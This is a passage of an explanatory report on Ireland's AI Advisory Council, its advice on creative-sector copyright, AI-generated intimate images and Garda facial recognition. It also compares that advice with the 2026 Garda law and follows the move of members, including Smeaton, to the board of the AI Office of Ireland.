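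- **Biometrics.** It again asked for a clear legal basis, special procurement rules, independent tests and audits, as the Law Society Gazette's *FRT use in policing 'high-risk'* (2025) reported. It left out the advice on judges and the warning about human checks.
- **Creative work.** It summarised the paper on the creative sector.

The case for the observatory is persuasive because, as the Council pointed out, low unemployment in Ireland could hide the first signs of disruption. But the report gives no costs for any of these new bodies. The Council promised fuller advice on skills and work, but by April 2026 the government's page of Council papers, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council*, still listed none on that subject.

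The report does not name its drafters. Smeaton's subgroup provided the main content of the education part, but nothing links him specifically to the rest.

### AI and the creative sector

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, chaired the subgroup that drafted the AI Advisory Council's *The Impact of AI on Ireland's Creative Sector* (2025). Its other members were Ahern, Bernard Harbor, Ronan Murphy and Emma Redmond. Smeaton was not in the subgroup, but according to the paper, he and every other Council member except Abeba Birhane supported the advice. Birhane agreed with parts of it but did not endorse it in full.

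Redmond's place on the subgroup gives some support to Kris Shrishak's complaint about an OpenAI lawyer on the Council. She was one of only five people who drafted this paper on how companies like her employer should get access to creative work, although it is unclear which parts she shaped.

The subgroup made eight recommendations, three of them about copyright. Irish law allows companies to copy works for data mining, including AI training, unless the author has reserved the rights. The European directive behind that law leaves this to the rightsholder, who may be a publisher or record company. The subgroup wanted the government to explain clearly how creators could opt out. It also favoured collective licensing, in which one organisation sells licences for many creators' work and shares out the royalties. The Spanish proposal it examined would cover creators who had never joined the organisation,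 unless they opted out. The subgroup admitted that this could disadvantage small and independent creators.

A third proposal concerned works that AI produces. Irish law can give copyright in these to whoever made the "arrangements necessary" to create them. The subgroup wanted to reserve copyright for human authors and give AI works a separate right, perhaps lasting only five years. It argued that this would protect artists from a flood of free AI material. This argument is doubtful, because the owner of such a right could still give the work away or sell it for almost nothing.

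The other recommendations were a voluntary European collection of creative works for AI training, support for artists who wanted to use AI, and an extension of Ireland's basic income pilot for artists to people who lost work to AI. The subgroup also proposed a "personality right" against digital imitation, and consent rules modelled on the agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike. The Irish Times' *Performers should have Hollywood-style AI protections, advisory group warns* (2025) led with the consent rules.

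Artists' organisations welcomed the Council's interest in their problems but wanted a seat on the Council, according to the Irish Examiner's *Irish artists appeal to Government to stop AI from profiting*. In their letter, they cited the paper for the claim that 24% of creators' income was at risk by 2028. In the paper, that figure applies only to music creators and comes from a study commissioned by CISAC, an international body that represents authors' societies.

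### AI-generated intimate images

In January 2026 the Council responded to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. Users had reportedly made and shared sexualised images of real people, including children, without consent. The Council's main recommendation was that Ireland use its presidency of the Council of the EU, in the second half of 2026, to seek a change to the EU AI Act. The change would ban AI practices that let users generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

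Irish Legal News' *Ireland told to use EU presidency* reports that the Council also wanted a standard national classification of online harms, including those that AI causes. Its remaining recommendations were to help victims report abuse and preserve evidence, and to run a public information campaign. *Minister Smyth welcomes advice from AI Advisory Council*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, says the campaign was recommended because some users might not realise that a tool was automatically publishing the images they made, and that this could be a crime.

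The Council considered Irish law strong enough to deal with people who shared intimate images of adults without consent and people who made or shared child abuse material. It did not claim that the law covered making such an image of an adult and keeping it private. Niamh Smyth, the minister of state, went further in The Irish Times' *Ireland should use EU presidency 'to ban AI tools'* (2026), saying it was illegal to create "these images" at all. The proposed European ban would make the distinction between making and sharing less important, because it would apply to tools that generate such images whether or not anyone shared them.

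This advice progressed much faster than the FRT paper. The Council published it on 15 January, and within days the government agreed to accept its key recommendations, according to The Irish Times' *State's EU presidency to include work on disabling non-consensual images* (2026). Neither the department nor the press named the drafters, so it is unclear whether Smeaton had any part in it.

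## What did government and parliament do with the advice?

The government acted quickly on the Council's advice about AI-generated intimate images, but it did not follow the main recommendation of the facial recognition paper. In July 2026 parliament gave the gardaí power to use the technology without requiring the independent test that the Council wanted first.

The ministers' first reactions showed little sign of this difference. In January 2026, according to Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Niamh Smyth promised to "carefully consider" the advice on intimate images and discuss it with others. She and Peter Burke had similarly welcomed the Council's other papers nearly a year earlier.

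### Guidelines for schools

The government promised guidelines for schools when it updated the national AI strategy in November 2024, three months before Smeaton's subgroup recommended them. The official guidance that followed therefore does not by itself show that anyone took the subgroup's advice.

Four months after the paper came out, Susan Leavy, one of its drafters, told a parliamentary committee that primary and secondary schools still needed a strategy for teaching AI and for access to tools such as language models (UCD, *Oireachtas committee hears need for national strategy on AI literacy*, 2025). She saw "a lot of promise" in AI for making education more accessible, but wanted every school to have equal access to it.

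### How the facial recognition law began

The government decided to legislate for facial recognition before the Council existed. The parliamentary briefing *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill* (McLaughlin, 2025) dates the plan to May 2022, when Helen McEntee, then minister for justice, announced it to a conference of gardaí. The Green Party opposed adding the power to a bill already before parliament, and in June 2023 the Taoiseach, Leo Varadkar, said the power would have a separate bill. The government published an outline that December, a month before the Council first met. The Council could still hope to influence the safeguards, but it had little chance of changing the decision.

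The gardaí based much of their case on the riot in Dublin on 23 November 2023. Drew Harris, then Garda Commissioner, told parliament's justice committee that eight people were viewing 22,000 hours of footage from that night, according to the Irish Examiner's *Facial recognition technology*. If they split the footage evenly and watched it all once, each would need 2,750 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Harris wanted software that could follow a masked rioter in distinctive clothing through the footage until the mask came off. Officers would then try to identify the person by normal police methods. He also said that a seized device can hold more than a million images of child abuse, and that viewing them can traumatise gardaí.

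The Irish Council for Civil Liberties told the newspaper that the technology was "intrusive, unreliable, and dangerous". It worried about wrongful suspicion, especially of women and ethnic minorities, and about people staying away from protests for fear of police monitoring. More accurate software would reduce wrongful suspicion but make protesters easier to recognise. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission was less hostile. It considered facial recognition a serious interference with individual rights but accepted that the gardaí needed to modernise their digital technology.

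### What the law allows

President Connolly signed the Bill on 16 July 2026, according to the President of Ireland's *Connolly signs the Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2026). The new law, the *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026*, takes effect only when the minister for justice makes an order to start it.

The Act permits "biometric analysis", in which software recognises and sorts people's physical or behavioural features in material the gardaí obtained during an investigation. They can use it to investigate offences that carry at least five years in prison, protect the security of the state or look for missing people, but only on recordings, not live footage. The Act does not permit "biometric identification", which means comparing someone's features with a database of named people to identify them.

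For example, gardaí who obtained a suspect's photograph during an investigation could search that investigation's CCTV footage for the same face, but they could not run an unknown face from the footage through a database of old mugshots. The government's 2023 outline would have allowed databases, so the Act is narrower in that respect. But the outline limited the technology to a list of specific offences, and the government replaced that list with the general five-year rule.

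The Council's Croke Park calculation remains relevant because it also involved comparing one suspect's photograph with a crowd of faces. The British tests of searches in custody databases are less directly relevant, since Irish law doesn't yet allow such searches.

The Act also has a fourth purpose, which was not in the Bill the government published in December 2025. Gardaí may use biometric analysis to cooperate with police forces abroad, and the five-year rule does not apply in these cases. They could therefore search for someone suspected of a minor crime in another country, if the search was necessary and proportionate, even though they could not do so for the same crime in Ireland. The Gist's *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat*, a highly critical commentary, objects to amendments that the Department of Justice introduced in the last days of the Dáil term and argues that the law could undermine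 protections for people across the EU.

| The Council's advice | The 2026 Act |
|---|---|
| Define in law what gardaí can use the technology for | Lists the purposes and the people they may search for |
| Define which images they can search | Allows only material from the relevant investigation |
| Put detailed rules in secondary legislation, not a code of practice | Requires a code, which both houses must approve and the minister must issue as an order |
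| Have trained judges decide on applications to use it | Has no application to a judge; a judge reviews its use afterwards |
| Get independent tests in realistic conditions before buying or using it | No requirement |
| Assess the effects on fundamental rights before buying it | Requires a human rights assessment of the code, not of the purchase |
| Have independent auditors check its use regularly | Requires the judge to report at least once a year |
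| Make suppliers explain their training data and report on bias | No requirement |

Several of the safeguards that resemble the Council's advice came from an earlier law. Parliament passed the Recording Devices Act in December 2023, before the Council's first meeting. That Act provided for a yearly review by a judge and for human rights assessments of codes of practice. The 2026 Act extends both to biometric analysis.

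Parliament will have to approve the code, which is a stronger safeguard than the 2023 Act provided. Under that Act, ministerial orders took effect unless one of the houses annulled them. Because the code will also be legally binding, it comes close to what the Council wanted from secondary legislation. However, the minister can approve "minor" changes without a vote or a public consultation, including those that reflect minor changes in the technology. A small adjustment to the software can have large effects, as lowering the match threshold did in the British tests. If the Irish code sets a threshold, parliament should want a vote before anyone lowers it.

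### A human check instead of a test

Parliament's justice committee had raised problems with accuracy and bias in February 2024, four months before the date on the Council's paper. It made 32 recommendations on the outline, which McLaughlin's digest of the published Bill (2025) lists alongside the Department of Justice's replies. The committee wanted the minister to address concerns about accuracy and about discrimination. It also wanted a way to withdraw a system that performed badly, and blind checks on samples of the results. The department's answer to all four points was essentially that garda staff would review the software's output. It did not mention an independent test in any of its replies.

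The department was therefore relying on human review, which the Council had specifically warned was not enough. The Act requires a member of garda staff to find the results "of sufficient reliability" before anyone uses them, but does not define that phrase. The department said that the reviewers would be trained, but the Act does not require this. Nor does it require them to be independent of the investigation, so an officer who already suspects someone could decide whether the software has identified that person. The 2023 Act, by contrast, requires an independent member to approve the use of number plate recognition.

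In February 2023 Simon Harris, then minister for justice, had also promised "a strict prior approval mechanism". The Act does not include one, though the code of practice could add it. The department pointed to a later bill on live facial recognition for any requirement to get a judge's permission.

The judge's yearly review may not reveal biased software. McLaughlin quotes the legal scholar TJ McIntyre, who argued that under similar arrangements a busy judge without staff or technical advisers relies too much on the body under review. The gardaí must record each use and the circumstances that led to it, but the Act does not require them to record error rates. A judge could find that officers had followed every rule without learning that the software made far more mistakes with one group than another.

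A court might still make the gardaí carry out the checks that parliament left out. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had broken their equality duty because they had never tried to find out whether their live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Irish public bodies have a similar duty under a 2014 law, and McLaughlin asks whether the gardaí would also have to check for such bias. The English ruling does not bind Irish courts, but a claimant in Ireland could cite it.

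The minister could reduce this risk by commissioning a test before the gardaí start using the software. He would need to do it soon for the results to affect what they buy, because the government has already allocated €86 million for body-worn cameras and the digital evidence system that will run the analysis.

### Does the law fit the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act treats retrospective facial recognition as high-risk and places specific duties on police forces that use it. But the term "biometric analysis" does not appear in the EU Act, and McLaughlin warned that this made its classification unclear, and therefore the gardaí's duties too. Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill* reports that a legal expert and civil rights campaigners made similar complaints while the Bill was in the Seanad, the upper house. The department replied to the justice committee that it had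 drafted the Bill to take account of European law. An EU regulation applies whatever term Ireland uses, so the classification should depend on what the software does.

The promised second bill would allow live facial recognition and searches of a database of named people. Ireland has to set up a database of facial images anyway, under an EU regulation on police cooperation known as Prüm II. The Irish Examiner describes two cases of live recognition in London. In one, a camera picked out a registered sex offender who was with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order. In the other, police wrongly stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black man who had just finished a shift with a community group. He said they held him for up to 30 minutes, until he showed them a photo of his passport.

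### Smeaton and the Council before parliament

In June 2025 Smeaton and Leavy spoke at the first meeting of a new Joint Oireachtas Committee on Artificial Intelligence. They appeared as members of the Insight research centre, alongside the state funding agency Research Ireland, according to Insight (2025). The committee questioned the witnesses for nearly two and a half hours on subjects including health, regulation, trust, the digital divide and education. Insight's notice does not include Smeaton's answers.

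Deirdre Ahern presented the Council's recommendations to the committee on 24 June. Trinity College Dublin's *Deirdre Ahern appearance at Joint Oireachtas Committee on AI* says she called for a well-resourced AI office and a regulatory sandbox. Before selling a product, a company can test it in a sandbox under a regulator's supervision and get advice on complying with the law.

The committee published its first interim report on 16 December 2025, with 85 recommendations. It wanted the government to make the Council permanent and fund it, according to eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report*. This would have eased the limits of relying on volunteers.

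The committee also said that state bodies should assess the risks of AI tools and test them for bias before deployment, which was close to what the Council had said about facial recognition. The government had published the Garda Bill five days earlier without any such requirement, and Parliament did not add one in the seven months it had to do so.

In June 2026 the committee's second interim report recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In such an assembly, members of the public hear evidence and make recommendations. It would partly answer Kris Shrishak's complaint that the people affected by AI policy had no guaranteed place on the Council, though it would not give seats to particular groups such as artists or teachers.

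### What happened to the Council?

According to its official page, the AI Advisory Council's initial term ended in January 2026, the same month it published its advice on intimate images. Smeaton still appeared in public as a member in May 2026, which suggests that the Council, or at least his membership, continued beyond that term.

Smeaton had left the Council by August. When Burke appointed the board of the AI Office of Ireland, he welcomed Ahern and Smeaton to it as "two former members" of the Council. The government does not appear to have announced whether the whole Council had ended or only these two had left. They would have had good reason to leave, because as members of an independent Council they might have had to criticise the Office they were now helping to govern.

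### The AI Office of Ireland

The Office's legal basis is the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026, which became law on 21 July. According to the Department of Enterprise's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board*, the Act makes the Office an independent statutory body and the central authority coordinating how Ireland applies the EU AI Act. The Office is the contact point for the European Commission, the public and the Irish regulators that apply the EU Act in their own fields. It also has to help those regulators get technical expertise, develop a consistent set of rules and promote the use of AI in Ireland.

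In February 2025, the Council asked the government to consider an "Irish AI Office" as a "central point of authority", according to Silicon Republic's *Irish advisory council for AI makes fresh recommendations*. But the EU AI Act already required every member state to have a single point of contact, so Ireland would have needed some kind of central office even without the Council's advice.

Smeaton is one of seven board members. The chair is Mary Doyle, a former senior civil servant, and the others include an accountant and two people who lead AI work at companies. Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland* reports that the members serve for five years and that Paul Byrne became the first chief executive a week before Doyle's appointment.

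The Council could only advise, so nobody could hold it responsible for the policies it recommended. The board covers a narrower subject, but it is legally responsible for overseeing how the Office carries out its functions under the 2026 Act. If the Office fails to coordinate the regulators properly, Smeaton and his colleagues share responsibility for putting that right. His new position gives him no personal power over schools, companies or the gardaí, because the board acts as a group and other regulators apply much of the law.

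The board will also have to protect the Office's independence. William Fry's *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes 85 recommendations* notes that witnesses, including the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, worried about this because the government planned to house the Office in the Department of Enterprise. The 2026 Act made the Office independent in law, but one of the seven board members, Michelle Kearney, works for the department and led the setting up of the Office. Her knowledge of it is useful, but she may find it harder than the others to challenge decisions she helped to make. The Office's duties could also conflict, since it must promote AI while coordinating the regulators who may need to restrict it.
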